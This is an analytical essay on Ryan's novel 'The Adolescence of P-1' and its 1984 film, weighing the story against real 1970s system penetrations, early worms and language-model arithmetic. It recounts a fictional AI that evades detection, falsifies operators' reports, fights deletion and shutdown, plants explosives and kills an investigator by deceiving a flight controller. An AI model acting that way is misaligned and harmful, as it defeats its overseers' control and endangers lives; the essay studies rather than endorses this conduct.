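The team left out most of the details an intruder would want but described a few flaws that computer centres could guard against. On OS/MVT, a long job could save its state in a file so that the computer could restart it from that point after a failure. The file contained sensitive system data, and the supervisor trusted it when reading it back, even though the user could have altered or forged it. Gregory needs a flaw of this general kind, and this one would be a good starting point.

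Exec 8 also had known security flaws. Abbott and colleagues concluded that Univac had not designed the system with security in mind, and that some of the flaws would remain until Univac redesigned parts of it. A program could run in any of four states on a Univac, depending on its privileges and on whether the hardware limited its use of memory. The team considered only one of these states safe.

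An intruder may not have needed much experience. In *Cyber systems didn't get much love from the H/P kids*, an online discussion of old computers, a programmer recalls finding a security hole in OS/360 about a month after first writing a program for it. A couple of dozen lines of code let anyone run in the supervisor state. The same hole later worked on a university's System/370, under a newer version of the operating system. This is one person's memory, but it resembles what Gregory does and supports the idea that a method learned on one IBM machine would work on others.

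Multics, a time-sharing system developed at MIT and sold by Honeywell, was a harder target because its designers had made security a requirement from the start. The Air Force wanted to know whether people with different security clearances could safely share a Multics system at the Pentagon. In *Multics Security Evaluation*, Karger and Schell (1974) found flaws in its hardware, software and operating procedures, and concluded that a malicious user could get in "at will with relatively minimal effort". They also judged Multics significantly more secure than other commercial systems. MIT already knew about some of the problems. In February 1974, Saltzer (1974) sent colleagues *Revision 6 of the list of Multics security holes*, which covered holes that his group had verified and nobody had yet fixed.

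Karger and Schell wrote a program, called the subverter, that somewhat resembles the young P-1. It ran a series of tests on the computer, by default every sixty seconds, to check whether the hardware would allow something it should have refused. It helped them find a way round one of the hardware's access checks, so automated trial and error could find a real hole in a protected computer by 1973. But the two men had chosen the tests using their close knowledge of the machine, and the subverter could only repeat them, with no way to invent new ones when they failed.

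IBM's VM/370 posed a different problem for an intruder. Its control program gave every user a virtual machine, which imitated a complete System/370 and ran its own operating system. Creasy, who had helped design the system and so was hardly neutral, wrote in *The Origin of the VM/370 Time-sharing System* that no virtual machine could compromise another. But *Hierarchical Approach to Computer System Integrity* (Donovan and Madnick, 1975) also discussed how this extra layer could improve security over a conventional design. If P-1 had taken over the supervisor inside a virtual machine, it would have controlled only the imitation. It might have reported the computer as captured while the real control program kept running underneath.

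The extra layer could be penetrated. C. R. Attanasio and two colleagues at IBM attacked VM/370 and described the results in *Penetrating an Operating System* (1976). Most of the weaknesses they found involved input and output, and they concluded that the system's best protection was the relative simplicity of its design.

Ryan therefore had good grounds for making the break-ins succeed, but he departs from the record by having a program carry them out. The real break-ins were the work of specialists who studied one system at a time, often by reading its code. P-1 starts with Gregory's method but has to find most of the others alone.

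### Getting to the next computer

The ARPANET, the Defense Department's research network and an ancestor of the Internet, connected computers over long distances, but it was too small to have carried P-1 to 20,000 mainframes (23,000 in the Palo Alto Networks review). In March 1977 the whole network had 111 host computers, three fewer than P-1 reports capturing in September 1974, at the start of its spread.

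American organisations had tens of thousands of general-purpose computers by the mid-1970s, so Ryan's total is large but possible. However, few of these machines had a line to another computer. In *The Animal Episode*, Walker, who worked with a Univac mainframe in 1975, describes most computers of that year as "isolated islands" that exchanged data on magnetic tapes or decks of cards. Modems, which let computer equipment communicate by telephone, mostly connected terminals to a central machine.

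Some commercial lines would have suited P-1. The card-reading terminals that sent jobs to a distant mainframe were sometimes small computers themselves, so one computer could send another a job by telephone. Large companies also leased permanent lines between their computer centres. VM/370 included a component for passing files between connected machines, and Creasy counted more than 2,500 installations of the system and its predecessors by 1981.

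A captured computer might also have called another through Tymnet or, from 1975, its competitor Telenet. But the receiving computer would have treated the caller as a person at a terminal and required an account and password. P-1 would have had to steal these before it could send a job. It could perhaps have found them on a captured machine, since people who used several services may have kept their passwords in files there.

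A program could also have looked for computers by telephone. According to *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991), David Gerrold's novel *When HARLIE Was One* includes a program named VIRUS that dials random phone numbers until another computer answers. A mainframe could have done this only if its owners had attached equipment for placing calls, and most calls would have reached a person.

Even with a line, P-1 would have worked slowly. In the mid-1970s, a computer connection over an ordinary telephone line commonly ran at 2,400 bits, or about 300 bytes, a second. The table shows how long a perfect transfer would take at that speed and at 50,000 bits a second, the speed of the ARPANET's main lines. The 100K program size is an assumption, because reviews don't give P-1's size at the start. The other two amounts are the average memory captured from each of the first 114 computers and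 the size of the history file.

| Amount sent | At 2,400 bits a second | At 50,000 bits a second |
|---|---|---|
| 100K program | 6 minutes | 16 seconds |
| 2.3 megabytes | 2.2 hours | 6.4 minutes |
| 115-megabyte history file | 4.7 days | 5.4 hours |

A small program could have spread quite quickly at these speeds. Its copies would have had much more trouble sharing what they had learned, so each might slowly have become a different program, which is not what happens in the novel.

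The variety of computers was a bigger obstacle than the speed of the lines. Fletcher (1973), in *The Octopus Computer Network*, described a network at Lawrence Livermore Laboratory with eight large computers: five from Control Data, two from Digital Equipment and one from Xerox. Each manufacturer had its own machine instructions, so a System/360 program would not have run on any of the eight. It wouldn't have run on a Univac 1108 either, partly because the Univac handled data in units of 36 bits and the System/360 used 32. Even if P-1 had reached Sheldon's computer centre without transmission errors, the computer there might not have been able to run it.

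P-1 could have avoided part of this problem by sending a program in FORTRAN, a language that most manufacturers supported. The receiving computer would have translated the program into its own instructions. But FORTRAN was meant for calculations and had no standard way to issue a privileged instruction or change a status word, so P-1 would still have needed to learn the new computer's machine language. P-1's routine analyzer, which works out the purpose of unfamiliar code, would have helped only after P-1 knew what each instruction did.

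This makes it hard to accept that P-1 could take over most of the large computers in the United States, as it does in Ryan's novel. IBM's share of the market would have given it plenty of targets, but even IBM's customers used several operating systems. A version of P-1 that took over only a few hundred IBM mainframes, at companies that had already connected them, would have been much easier to believe.

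### Programs that copied themselves

A few real programs had moved or copied themselves between computers before Ryan's novel came out, and others followed in the next eleven years. Spafford defines a worm as a program that runs independently and can send a complete working copy of itself to other machines. A virus adds itself to another program and runs only when that program does. Sheldon prefers to call P-1 a worm, which is correct by these definitions.

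| Program | Date | Computers | Reach | How people found out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creeper | 1971 | PDP-10s running TENEX | At most 28 | The operators had agreed to it |
| ANIMAL | January 1975 | Univacs running Exec 8 | Numerous sites within a month or so | A game appeared in their directories |
| Xerox worms | Late 1970s | Xerox Altos | Over 100 | The researchers ran them openly |
| Christmas Tree | December 1987 | IBM mainframes running VM | University networks and IBM's own | Copies clogged the networks |
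| Internet worm | 2 November 1988 | Sun 3 and VAX computers running Unix | About 3,000 to 6,000 | Computers slowed down and failed |

Bob Thomas of Bolt Beranek and Newman wrote Creeper to show that a running program could move across the ARPANET. Creeper would start printing a file, stop, find another computer running TENEX, transfer itself and its files there, and start again. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) adds that it used only one machine at a time. Thomas's colleague Ray Tomlinson then wrote a version that could also leave copies behind, and another program, Reaper, to find the copies and shut them down.

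Reaper, the real counterpart of Gregory's killer program, had a far easier job. According to *50 years of malware?* (Kopriva, 2021), Reaper had only about 28 computers to visit, and their operators were all cooperating. Creeper also made no attempt to hide, and it printed a message inviting people to catch it.

ANIMAL is a better test of Ryan's story, because it spread between ordinary businesses without anyone's permission. Walker had written it as a game in which the computer guessed what animal the player was thinking of. Other Univac users kept asking for copies, and he got tired of mailing tapes, so in January 1975 he added a routine named PERVADE. While somebody played, PERVADE checked every directory the player was allowed to change and put the current version of the game in any that had an old copy or none.

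Several people shared some of those directories, and when they played the game, it spread to their own. Eventually someone with special privileges would play it, and PERVADE would copy the game into the system library, where every user could find it. Walker's game didn't break the operating system's rules or exploit a flaw in it. It travelled between computer centres on the tapes that Univac sites regularly exchanged, and went from San Francisco to a machine near Washington in about a week. When some engineers there tried to run a thermal design program, the game asked them to think of an animal.

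All of this happened on Exec 8, the system that Sheldon trusted, two years before the novel appeared. ANIMAL shows that a program could spread widely on Exec 8 without seizing control of anything, because users would carry it and run it themselves. Gregory might have spread P-1 with much less work by hiding it in a good game. ANIMAL doesn't prove, however, that a stranger's program could have seized Exec 8's supervisor.

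ANIMAL stopped spreading after Univac released a version of the operating system in 1976 that stored information about files in a new format. PERVADE misread the format and found nowhere to put a copy. Walker says a programmer could easily have adapted it, but he had moved on and nobody else did the work. P-1 is supposed to adapt itself, so after a similar update it would have to detect the change, work out the new format and rewrite its own code.

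The worms that John Shoch and Jon Hupp built at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto came closer to P-1's use of spare capacity. They ran on Altos, early personal computers connected by a local network. Many Altos sat idle at night, and the part of a worm running on one sent messages to others to check whether they were free. When a free Alto responded, the worm sent it a request to restart and load a copy. The researchers could not have forced an Alto to do this, because Xerox had designed the machines so that nobody could take control of a running program from the network.

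Each part of a worm regularly sent its status to all the others, so that they could replace any part that disappeared. Each round of updates took n × (n − 1) messages for n computers. Many worms had only three or four parts, and four parts needed 12 messages. With 20,000 computers, P-1 would have needed almost 400 million messages per round. It would have had to organise its copies in smaller groups, and most copies would have had little information about the rest.

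Shoch and Hupp also found that a temporary fault could turn one worm into two. If somebody disconnected the cable in the middle, the part at each end would treat the other as lost and search for a replacement. After the repair, there were twice as many parts as there should have been. P-1 depended on telephone lines, which must have failed often, but reviews of the novel never mention P-1 encountering a duplicate of itself.

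One night the researchers left a small worm running, and by morning it had crashed dozens of computers. They thought a copy had probably become corrupted, so each new machine loaded it and failed, and the worm then looked for another. Some of the Altos were behind locked doors, but the researchers had prepared an emergency message to stop every worm. It worked, leaving 100 dead machines around the building. Gregory also sends out a command to stop his program, but the Xerox worms, unlike his program, could not ignore one. Shoch and Hupp, who recommend Ryan's novel in their acknowledgements, described the all-powerful "tapeworm" of John Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* as far beyond what anyone could build in 1982.

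In December 1987, ten years after the novel appeared, a real program called Christmas Tree spread between IBM mainframes. A student in West Germany had sent it out as a greeting. When a recipient ran it, the program drew a Christmas tree on the screen, looked up the names of people the user corresponded with, and sent each of them a copy. It soon reached IBM's internal network and clogged it. It did not break into any system, and each copy did nothing until someone ran it.

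The Internet worm of 1988 is the closest match to P-1, because it broke into computers and ran without help. Spafford explains in *A Failure to Learn from the Past* that it exploited flaws in two common network programs, guessed passwords from lists of words, and used trusted connections between computers. Once it found a way in, it sent 99 lines of C code. The target computer translated the code into its own instructions and ran it to fetch the rest of the worm.

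The worm's author had to prepare a separate version of the main program for each type of computer, so it could run only on Sun 3s and on VAXes with a particular family of Unix systems. The Internet had about 60,000 hosts by then, more than 500 times as many as the ARPANET of 1977, and the worm affected 5 to 10 percent of them. That network had three times as many computers as P-1 ever captured, but a real program that spread by breaking in reached less than a third of P-1's total.

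None of these programs could learn, though several failed in ways that learning might have prevented. The Internet worm infected the same computers repeatedly until some could no longer work. The runaway Xerox worm kept loading a copy that crashed every machine it reached. If either had recorded its results and changed its behaviour accordingly, as P-1 does, it might have lasted longer. *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life* (Spafford, 1994) attributes the small number of later worms to the difficulty of writing them, because the programmer had to understand both the network and the systems at the other end. Ryan's most important invention is a program that can learn this by itself.

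### Whether anyone would notice

The government's advice suggests that computer centres with such lax controls were common enough to worry about, though Sheldon could not believe in them. Abbott and colleagues asked who examined a Univac's activity records, and how often. They suggested that each site give the job to a security officer, and that the computer print the important entries in a more readable form than the existing tables.

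An administrator who read every line of Exec 8's log could still have missed an intruder. The log showed which files a job had reserved, which were not necessarily the files it had opened. If a user's program handled its own errors, the log might never record that it had tried to enter forbidden memory. The newest entries also sat in a temporary file until the next update and were lost if the computer crashed before then, which gave an intruder who knew this a good reason to crash it.

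Karger and Schell hid a few extra instructions in Multics that let anyone with the right password read or change protected memory. The staff regularly checked the dates on system files for signs of tampering, so the two men reset the dates. They called passwords and audit records "security blankets" on a system whose basic protections didn't work. Looking back in *Thirty Years Later* (2002), they thought that this use of hidden code mattered considerably more than any single flaw they had found.

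So P-1 doesn't need its administrators to be quite as careless as Sheldon thought. Diligence won't help them much as long as they rely on reports from the captured computer. Many of them may not have cared anyway. When ANIMAL spread, the managers of the affected systems were amused, and Walker could hardly get any of them to consider what a harmful program might have done.

Sheldon's point about the bills is stronger, because they came from outside. Clifford Stoll began the hunt for his intruder in 1986 after two accounting programs at his laboratory disagreed by 75 cents. Mistakes could also have given P-1 away. Karger and Schell practised their attacks on an Air Force computer before trying them at MIT, where they feared that a crash would reveal what they were doing. They still crashed MIT's computer twice through typing errors. P-1 would have had to avoid such accidents while experimenting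 on thousands of machines.

P-1 would probably have been discovered. If the staff at each of 20,000 computers had only one chance in 10,000 of discovering it in a year, its chance of staying hidden everywhere for that year would be about 14 percent. If the chance of discovery at each computer were one in 1,000, P-1's chance would be roughly one in 500 million. One discovery would not always have been fatal, since P-1 deletes itself when it thinks somebody is suspicious, but deletion would not have protected it if the staff had already saved a copy. Programmers at Berkeley and MIT had captured the Internet worm by the morning after its release, and Berkeley had published a first set of countermeasures in less than twelve hours.

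Backups would have made the deletions less useful. Computer centres regularly copied their disks to magnetic tape and stored the tapes in a vault, where P-1 could not erase them. P-1 controlled the supervisor, so it could have left itself out of the copies, but those copies could also have helped it survive. When Walker's colleagues proposed a program to hunt down ANIMAL, he pointed out that some archive tapes stayed on the shelf for decades and that a single surviving copy could start it spreading again.

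## How the program becomes a mind and tries to secure its future

When P-1 contacts Gregory again, it explains how it became aware. Gregory had built it to seek storage and avoid detection. The first goal acted much like hunger, and the second like fear. Once P-1 had captured enough memory, the two together made it conscious.

One Goodreads reviewer of *The Adolescence of P-1* likes how P-1's character grows out of its two aims, because a program that takes everything it can and hides from everyone might well become haughty, aggressive and paranoid. Another complains of hand-waving, and a third sums up P-1's awakening as "Magic happens".

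Hunger and fear explain P-1's behaviour better than they explain its awareness. In its first few days, P-1 captured 114 computers and survived an attempt to kill it, none of which required it to be conscious. Ryan never makes clear what extra memory adds apart from more room. The comparison with hunger is also loose, because an animal stops looking for food when it is full, but Gregory set no limit on how much storage P-1 should seek.

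The step from fearing detection to fearing death is easier to follow. A deleted copy can't collect storage, so a program that learns from its results might come to treat deletion as a failure. Later theorists argued something close to this about goals in general. P-1 eventually says, "Gregory, I don't want to die," a line that Palo Alto Networks quotes.

Ryan has the program come to life early. After Gregory's attempt to destroy it fails, the narrator says it has become "Alive", and Byte describes the program's silence as a refusal to talk to him. At that point it has about 260 megabytes and apparently knows no English. Over the next two years or more, it learns English and its own history, and forms a plan.

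### A past and a language

P-1 kept rewriting its own code to make it more efficient, but improved code doesn't show how it was improved. Likewise, a matchbox with nine blue beads doesn't show which games put them there. The history file made up for this by letting P-1 go back to an old failure and look for a different cause.

The file grew to 115 megabytes, enough for 1.15 million entries if each took 100 bytes. P-1 controlled 7,700 computers when it began the file, so recording one decision per minute on each of them would have filled that space in two and a half hours. P-1 must have thrown away nearly everything and kept summaries, which required it to judge which events would matter later.

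Because P-1 started the file late, it had no record of its beginnings. *1977 near-future thriller still relevant in 2014* compares P-1 to a man with amnesia who wants to understand his history. Its one clue was Gregory's name in the code's remarks, and P-1 began to wonder who he was.

P-1 learned about everyone else by reading. Publishers and newspapers had begun to set type by computer, so their text passed through machines it controlled. According to Byte, it read the complete works of Shakespeare, Conan Doyle and Faulkner, among others, and read the *Los Angeles Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* every day. By the time it contacts Gregory, it sounds like a well-educated adult.

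### Power cuts and people

While exploring the telephone companies' switching systems, P-1 identifies two things that could destroy it, power failures and human beings. Its many copies already protect it from most power failures, which stop only the computers in one area. People are harder to guard against because they can cooperate, and once they knew what to look for, they could search every computer in the country.

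In a scene that Byte quotes, P-1 impresses its human companions by turning its hardware off and on again. It rightly says that the hard part is getting the power back. A program can't run on a computer that is off, so P-1 would need a timer or another of its computers to turn the power back on. It credits the trick to an engineering change installed on 2 November 1976. IBM's engineers visited customers to make such changes, so P-1 may have sent out an order that looked routine.

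Controlling the switch does not protect P-1 from a power failure or a cut cable. For long-term safety it wants a well-defended building with its own supplies, and it comes to suspect that the military has one in West Virginia. This is Pi Delta, which simulates global war and works on codes. It has three linked System/360 Model 105s, a model that Byrd doubts IBM ever built, and it can run for long periods without outside help.

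P-1's best protection is that nobody is looking for it, and it loses this protection when it tries to investigate Pi Delta through two captured computers. The site's security procedures keep P-1 from taking control, and the staff discover the attempt. Military investigators then pursue P-1 for the rest of the book.

P-1 can rewrite any program it finds, but it can't build a machine or walk into a laboratory. It needs a person to do these things, and Gregory is the obvious choice. When his employer's mainframe stops and types CALL GREGORY, he assumes at first that somebody at another site is playing with the message system. He then types his old status command, which a prankster would be unlikely to know. The reply lists 20,195 computers and 5,805 megabytes.

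### Crysto

P-1 wants Gregory to recruit Wilfred Hundley, a scientist working on cryogenic memory, which stores data at very low temperatures. Kirkus Reviews describes the result P-1 hopes for as "everlasting security". P-1 uses its control of the banks' computers to give Gregory a grant so he can work on the memory full-time. He and Linda set up a company and persuade Hundley to join it.

The new memory, called Crysto, is faster than core memory and holds much more. The company plans a four-gigabyte unit, with about 2,000 times the memory of the System/370 that Waterloo received in 1974. The unit is supposed to hold all of P-1, but P-1 already occupies 5,805 megabytes, and four gigabytes is only 4,096.

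The figures can be reconciled, because much of the space P-1 occupies must hold duplicates. If each of its 20,195 computers holds a 100K copy of the program, the copies take up about 1,970 megabytes. P-1 would need only one copy in a single memory, and the remaining 3,835 megabytes or so would fit with about 260 to spare.

A Goodreads reviewer says that Crysto has four billion "addresses" in a cylinder measuring 150 by 400 millimetres. Assuming 64 bits per address, he calculates a capacity of 256 gigabytes and points out that his laptop holds more. But 64 bits are eight bytes, so the total would be 32 gigabytes. A System/360 gave every byte its own address, so four gigabytes is the more natural reading.

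Most System/360s couldn't have used all of Crysto as ordinary memory. Their 24-bit addresses could cover only about 16 million bytes, and Crysto has 256 times as many. Hundley would have had to change the processor as well, or P-1 would have had to treat Crysto as a very fast disk.

### Burke and the bargain

John Burke, the Navy investigator, works out that the intruder at Pi Delta is a program and traces it to Gregory. Faced with arrest and prison, Gregory goes to Pi Delta with Hundley, and they persuade P-1 to become the site's security monitor. The arrangement gives P-1 access to the building it had failed to enter and the military a guard that knows a great deal about breaking into computers.

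Neither side has much reason to trust the other. P-1 plants explosives around the building in case somebody attacks. It compiles a detailed personality profile of everyone it deals with, and concludes from Burke's that he will always be dangerous.

P-1 kills Burke by changing what a flight controller sees on a screen. The controller gives the pilot instructions that would be sensible if the display were accurate, and the plane flies into the ground. P-1 had used this kind of deception since 1974, when it began falsifying reports for computer operators, who lost only some storage as a result. Palo Alto Networks says that P-1 causes more than one death through its control of transport and hospital computers.

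*1977 near-future thriller still relevant in 2014* treats P-1's murder of Burke as the end of its childhood, when it becomes accountable for its actions. Burke had tracked P-1 down and threatened its helpers, so its fear of him has some basis. But P-1 kills him for what a profile predicts he will do, after it has already reached an agreement with the people he works for.

### The assault and the last message

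The military decides that P-1 is unstable and attacks. P-1 tries to transmit itself elsewhere over the site's microwave links, but the soldiers discover this and destroy the antennas.

P-1 would have needed a lot of warning to save everything. Sending four gigabytes would have taken more than a week at 50,000 bits a second, the speed of the ARPANET's main lines, and about six hours on a link thirty times as fast. A bare 100K copy of the program could have been sent in 16 seconds on the slower link, so P-1 had a good chance of getting its program out but almost no chance of saving its full memory.

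As the soldiers push into the underground complex, P-1 sets off some of its explosives. It then agrees to let them through to avoid more deaths. They reach the computer room and begin placing charges, and they kill Gregory when he tries to stop them. P-1 then detonates the rest of its explosives.

One reviewer on Goodreads found this ending rushed because P-1's final decision seemed to contradict a purpose it had stated a page or two earlier, but the epilogue changed his mind. If P-1 has a copy elsewhere, it can destroy the building without destroying itself, and the explosion persuades the military that there is nothing left to hunt. P-1 may also have acted out of grief or anger, since it had just given way to save lives and the soldiers had killed the person it was closest to.

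Byte describes P-1 as "playing possum". It had survived in much the same way in 1974, when Gregory took its silence as proof that it was dead, and this time the military makes the same mistake. When P-1 finally answers Linda in Waterloo, it first tells her to keep quiet, with the pig Latin "OOLCAY ITAY".

### What Byrd objected to

Readers often object that the computers of the 1970s were too small for a mind like P-1's. Cisin (2020), in *Odd book*, a message to a mailing list about old computers, calls it unrealistic to put such a system on 1970s System/360s with less than four gigabytes. Donald Byrd's article in Byte argues almost the reverse, though people sometimes credit him with the same objection.

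Byrd estimated from P-1's 20,195 computers and 5,805 megabytes that it had about 250 times the memory and speed of the CYBER 205, which he took to be the largest and fastest computer in existence. He said the true figure might be 25 or 2,500, but that it didn't matter because brute force was an ineffective way to achieve intelligence.

His example was chess. In theory, a computer could play perfectly by following every possible line of play to the end of the game. There are, by a conservative estimate, 10<sup>120</sup> possibilities, and a CYBER 205 would need at least 10<sup>105</sup> years to examine them. A computer 250 times as powerful would still need 4 × 10<sup>102</sup> years.

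Byrd thought P-1's reading was just as hopeless. It could recognise a word and look it up in a dictionary, but early translation programs had done that without getting any closer to understanding. If P-1 could reach a third-grader's level, it might work its way up through children's books. But in 1981 nobody could write a program that understood English that well or could learn to.

The best real programs understood very little. Terry Winograd's SHRDLU could discuss coloured blocks on an imaginary table in ordinary English, but nothing else. Patrick Winston's program learned to recognise arches and tables from examples, but only if a teacher labelled them. P-1 has no teacher after it escapes, and its only programmer is an undergraduate who Ryan says is not a genius.

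Byrd compared P-1 with Spartacus, the computer in James Hogan's *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*. A team of experts gives Spartacus an instinct for survival and then attacks it in increasingly serious ways, so that it learns from each new problem. It ends up knowing far less than P-1, and it never learns English.

Byrd also disliked the routine generator, the part of P-1 that supposedly supplies creativity. He doubted that a single component could do that. He illustrated this with Douglas Hofstadter's story about an operating system that became very slow when about 35 people used it. Hofstadter joked that the programmers should find the number 35 in the code and change it to 60. No such number existed, because the limit came from how the whole system worked.

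This is a good argument against a creativity module, but a weaker one against the story about hunger and fear. Ryan has P-1's awareness arise from two aims, a learning program, and a great deal of memory, rather than from a module for awareness. This is much closer to Hofstadter's example than Byrd allowed.

Byrd suggested that Ryan could have made the story more plausible by setting it in the 1990s, using IBM 390s and making Gregory a genius. (IBM did launch a System/390 in 1990.) The suggestion of newer computers is odd, because Byrd thought that computing power didn't matter. He presumably expected another fifteen or twenty years of research to supply the missing ideas.

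### Could P-1 have learned English?

Programs have since learned English largely by reading. A language model learns by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in a huge collection of text, and stores the results as millions or billions of numbers. It doesn't need a dictionary or a teacher to get started. The table applies that method to P-1's computers, assuming that each can carry out a million instructions a second and that the telephone lines cause no delay.

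| Task | Further assumptions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Store a model in 5,800 megabytes | Four bits for each number | 11.6 billion numbers |
| Produce one word | 20,000 computers; two instructions for each number | 1.2 seconds |
| Train the model | The same computers; a trillion words or word-parts; six instructions for each number, each time | 110,000 years |

P-1's memory is surprisingly good. A model with 11.6 billion numbers is small today, but it can hold a convincing conversation in English. At a little over a second per word, P-1 would have kept up reasonably well with an electric typewriter.

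The real speed would have been lower. A million instructions a second was about right for a large machine such as Waterloo's Model 75, but many System/360s were far slower, and all of them were also running their owners' work. The telephone lines would have slowed P-1 even more. A language model calculates in layers, and each layer needs the results of the one before. Suppose P-1 had forty layers and each passed 10,000 bytes to the next. At 2,400 bits a second, each transfer would take 33 seconds, so a single word would take 22 minutes and a ten-word reply to Gregory nearly four hours.

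This gives P-1 a better reason to want Crysto than Ryan could have known. In a single memory, the layers could exchange results without using the telephone, but P-1 would give up the other 20,000 processors. Four gigabytes could hold a model of about eight billion numbers, and one computer running a million instructions a second would need four and a half hours to produce each word. If Pi Delta's three computers were each ten times as fast as that, they could together produce a word in about nine minutes. That is still slow, but P-1 was right to want the biggest computers in the country along with the new memory.

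The idea fails because training the model would have taken P-1's computers 110,000 years, and P-1 had three at most. It could have trained a smaller model. A common rule of thumb is to use about twenty words or word-parts of text for each number in the model. On that basis, 20,000 computers could have trained a model with about 125 million numbers in three years, roughly the size of the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. That version could write grammatical sentences but soon became incoherent, and it could not have run a company or deceived a flight controller. P-1 also controlled far fewer than 20,000 computers for most of the three years.

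P-1 might also have run short of text. If its three newspapers each printed 100,000 words a day, they would supply about 330 million words in three years. The smaller model needs 2.5 billion, so P-1 would have had to find another 22,000 books of 100,000 words each. The larger model needs a trillion words, or about ten million such books.

People learn English from far less text than this, so the figures apply to one method and aren't a minimum for intelligence. P-1 might have learned from its newspapers if it had discovered a much more efficient method. But Ryan gives it only the matchboxes and a routine generator, and it would have had to invent a better method than the one that eventually worked, in under three years.

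Byrd was therefore right that Ryan had no believable account of how P-1 learned to understand what it read. He was wrong that a program could get nothing from reading unaided, and his chess example was a poor guide to learning. He also mentioned a better example, Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which a child could beat at first but which improved greatly over thousands of games. Practice on a much larger scale later worked for language too, but it takes an immense amount of computing. The figure of 250, which Byrd thought didn't matter, was far too small. Cisin was closer to the real obstacle, although P-1 had more than four gigabytes in total and was short of processing speed instead.

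## The 1984 television film and the book's reputation among programmers

Donald Byrd thought Ryan's story would have been easier to believe with the bigger computers of the 1990s. The Canadian Broadcasting Corporation's 1984 television film updated the story but gave Gregory a much smaller computer.

René Bonnière directed the film, *Hide and Seek*, from a script by Barry Wexler. Bob Martin plays Gregory and Ingrid Veninger plays Jessica. TView's *Hide and Seek (1984)* lists the running time as 57 minutes, and TMDB's *Hide and Seek (1984)* lists it as 56. B&S About Movies' *Hide and Seek (1984)* gives the fullest account of the plot. Gregory, whose friends call him "Hacker", attends a Toronto high school. He writes a program called P-1, which becomes aware of itself, takes over other computers and gets into the mainframe of a nuclear power station.

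### When and where it was shown

The CBC most likely first broadcast the film on Sunday 4 March 1984, as an episode of its drama series *For the Record*. Online databases give later dates, 8 April in Streamline's *For the Record* and 1 July in TView and TMDB.

The order of the episodes helps to settle the date. In a history of the series for *Cinema Canada* in April 1985, the screenwriter Gail Henley lists *Hide and Seek* third of the six films that season, between *I Love a Man in Uniform* and *Slim Obsession*. Streamline dates those two to 26 February and 11 March, which leaves one free Sunday between them. It also mistakenly lists *A Change of Heart* twice, at the beginning of the season and near the end. The July date is months too late for a series that, according to Henley, showed its new films in February and March, so it may be the date of a repeat.

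B&S About Movies describes *For the Record* as a daytime series for young adults, but Henley calls it the CBC's prime-time flagship. The series began in 1976 with dramas drawn from the news, and the premier of Alberta sued the network over one of them, *Tar Sands*. After that the producers turned from politics to social problems. The 1984 season also included films about dieting, a rape trial and a woman trying to get ahead in business. A science fiction novel was therefore an unusual choice, though home computers and nuclear power were topical.

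Money may also explain some of the changes to the story. Paul Eichhorn reports in *For the Record*, a 1998 article in the film magazine *Take One*, that two of the series' executive producers remembered shooting episodes in eight to ten days for between $80,000 and $120,000. The crews used real buildings instead of sets where they could, and sometimes did the actors' make-up in a high school cafeteria. A crew working this way could borrow a school fairly easily, but would have found it much harder to stage the assault on Pi Delta.

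The film sold well abroad. Henley calls it the biggest sale ever of a one-hour drama and names twelve countries that bought it, including Brunei, Hungary and the United States. She presumably means the biggest by revenue, because *A Far Cry from Home*, a 1981 film, sold in more than twenty markets.

In the United States, the public broadcaster PBS showed the film on 7 January 1985, according to TheTVDB. It was part of *WonderWorks*, a series of family films mostly based on children's books. The reviewer at B&S About Movies first saw it there and thinks the children's label put off teenagers who would have enjoyed it.

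### A smaller computer and a different target

An episode guide to the American series, *WonderWorks (1984)*, describes the film as the story of a computer whiz who writes a program to help a friend with her homework. The friend is presumably Jessica. In Ryan's novel, by contrast, Gregory wants to take over the university's computer from the start.

| | Novel | Film |
|---|---|---|
| Gregory | University student, then a professional programmer | High school student |
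| Main setting | Waterloo, then the United States | Toronto |
| Computers he uses | Shared IBM mainframes | Home computers |
| Original purpose of the program | To get control of the supervisor | To help with homework, according to *WonderWorks (1984)* |
| The site that matters most | Pi Delta, a military computing centre | A nuclear power station |
| Why P-1 goes there | For computing power and protection | By accident (TMDB), or to get a weapon (B&S About Movies) |

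The home computers remove the problem that Gregory spends much of the novel trying to solve. B&S About Movies mentions TRS-80s and Commodore 64s. A Commodore 64 had no supervisor state, because it had only one user and nobody else's work to protect. Any program Gregory ran on it would already control the whole machine. He would face the kind of barrier Ryan describes only when the program reached a larger computer.

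Home computers were also a poor source of memory. A Commodore 64 had 64K, so P-1 would have needed the full memory of about 93,000 of them to match the 5,805 megabytes it reports in the novel. It could have reached only those that were switched on and connected by modem. At 300 bits a second, a common speed for home modems, sending 64K took about half an hour, during which nobody in the house could use the telephone. Turning the computer off would have erased whatever P-1 had put in its memory.

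Ryan's P-1 can run on its hosts' spare capacity because a mainframe runs day and night for many people, none of whom knows everything the machine is doing. The owner of a home computer would soon notice it slowing down. A program that needed more memory would therefore have good reason to move from the computer in Gregory's bedroom to a large institution's as soon as it could, and in the film it does. But P-1's slow accumulation of computing power, which takes about three years in the novel, is hard to fit into an hour about a schoolboy.

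The power station makes a bigger difference to what P-1 wants. Almost everything about Pi Delta is useful to a program that needs somewhere to live, including its three linked computers, guards and independent supplies. A power station's computers monitor and control the plant, so they would probably add little to P-1's memory. Electricity might have been a good reason to go there, because the novel's P-1 regards power failures as one of the two things that could destroy it, but none of the synopses gives this reason.

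According to TMDB and TView, the program gets into the power station by accident. According to B&S About Movies, it plans to use the station as a weapon to subjugate humanity. Both could be true if P-1 finds the station by chance and only then decides to use it as a weapon.

The accidental version is closer to Ryan's novel. His program tries every computer it can reach, and a program that does this for long enough will eventually find a computer that controls something dangerous, even if it isn't seeking power over anyone. The weapon makes P-1 a more familiar villain. P-1 is dangerous in the novel too, but it asks the military for a safe place to stay.

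### The resemblance to WarGames

*WarGames* opened in American cinemas in June 1983, nine months before the CBC showed *Hide and Seek*. In *WarGames*, a high school student uses a home computer and a modem to get into a military computer that simulates nuclear war. He starts what he thinks is a game, and the military mistakes it for a Soviet attack. B&S About Movies reports that many science fiction fans call *Hide and Seek* a "ripoff".

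The novel, at least, could not have borrowed from *WarGames*, because Ryan published it in 1977 and Lawrence Lasker and Walter Parkes began the script that became *WarGames* in 1979, under the title *The Genius*. Ryan's book already had a young intruder and a secret military computer that simulates global war. Lasker and Parkes could have borrowed from Ryan, but a similar idea two years later is very weak evidence that they did.

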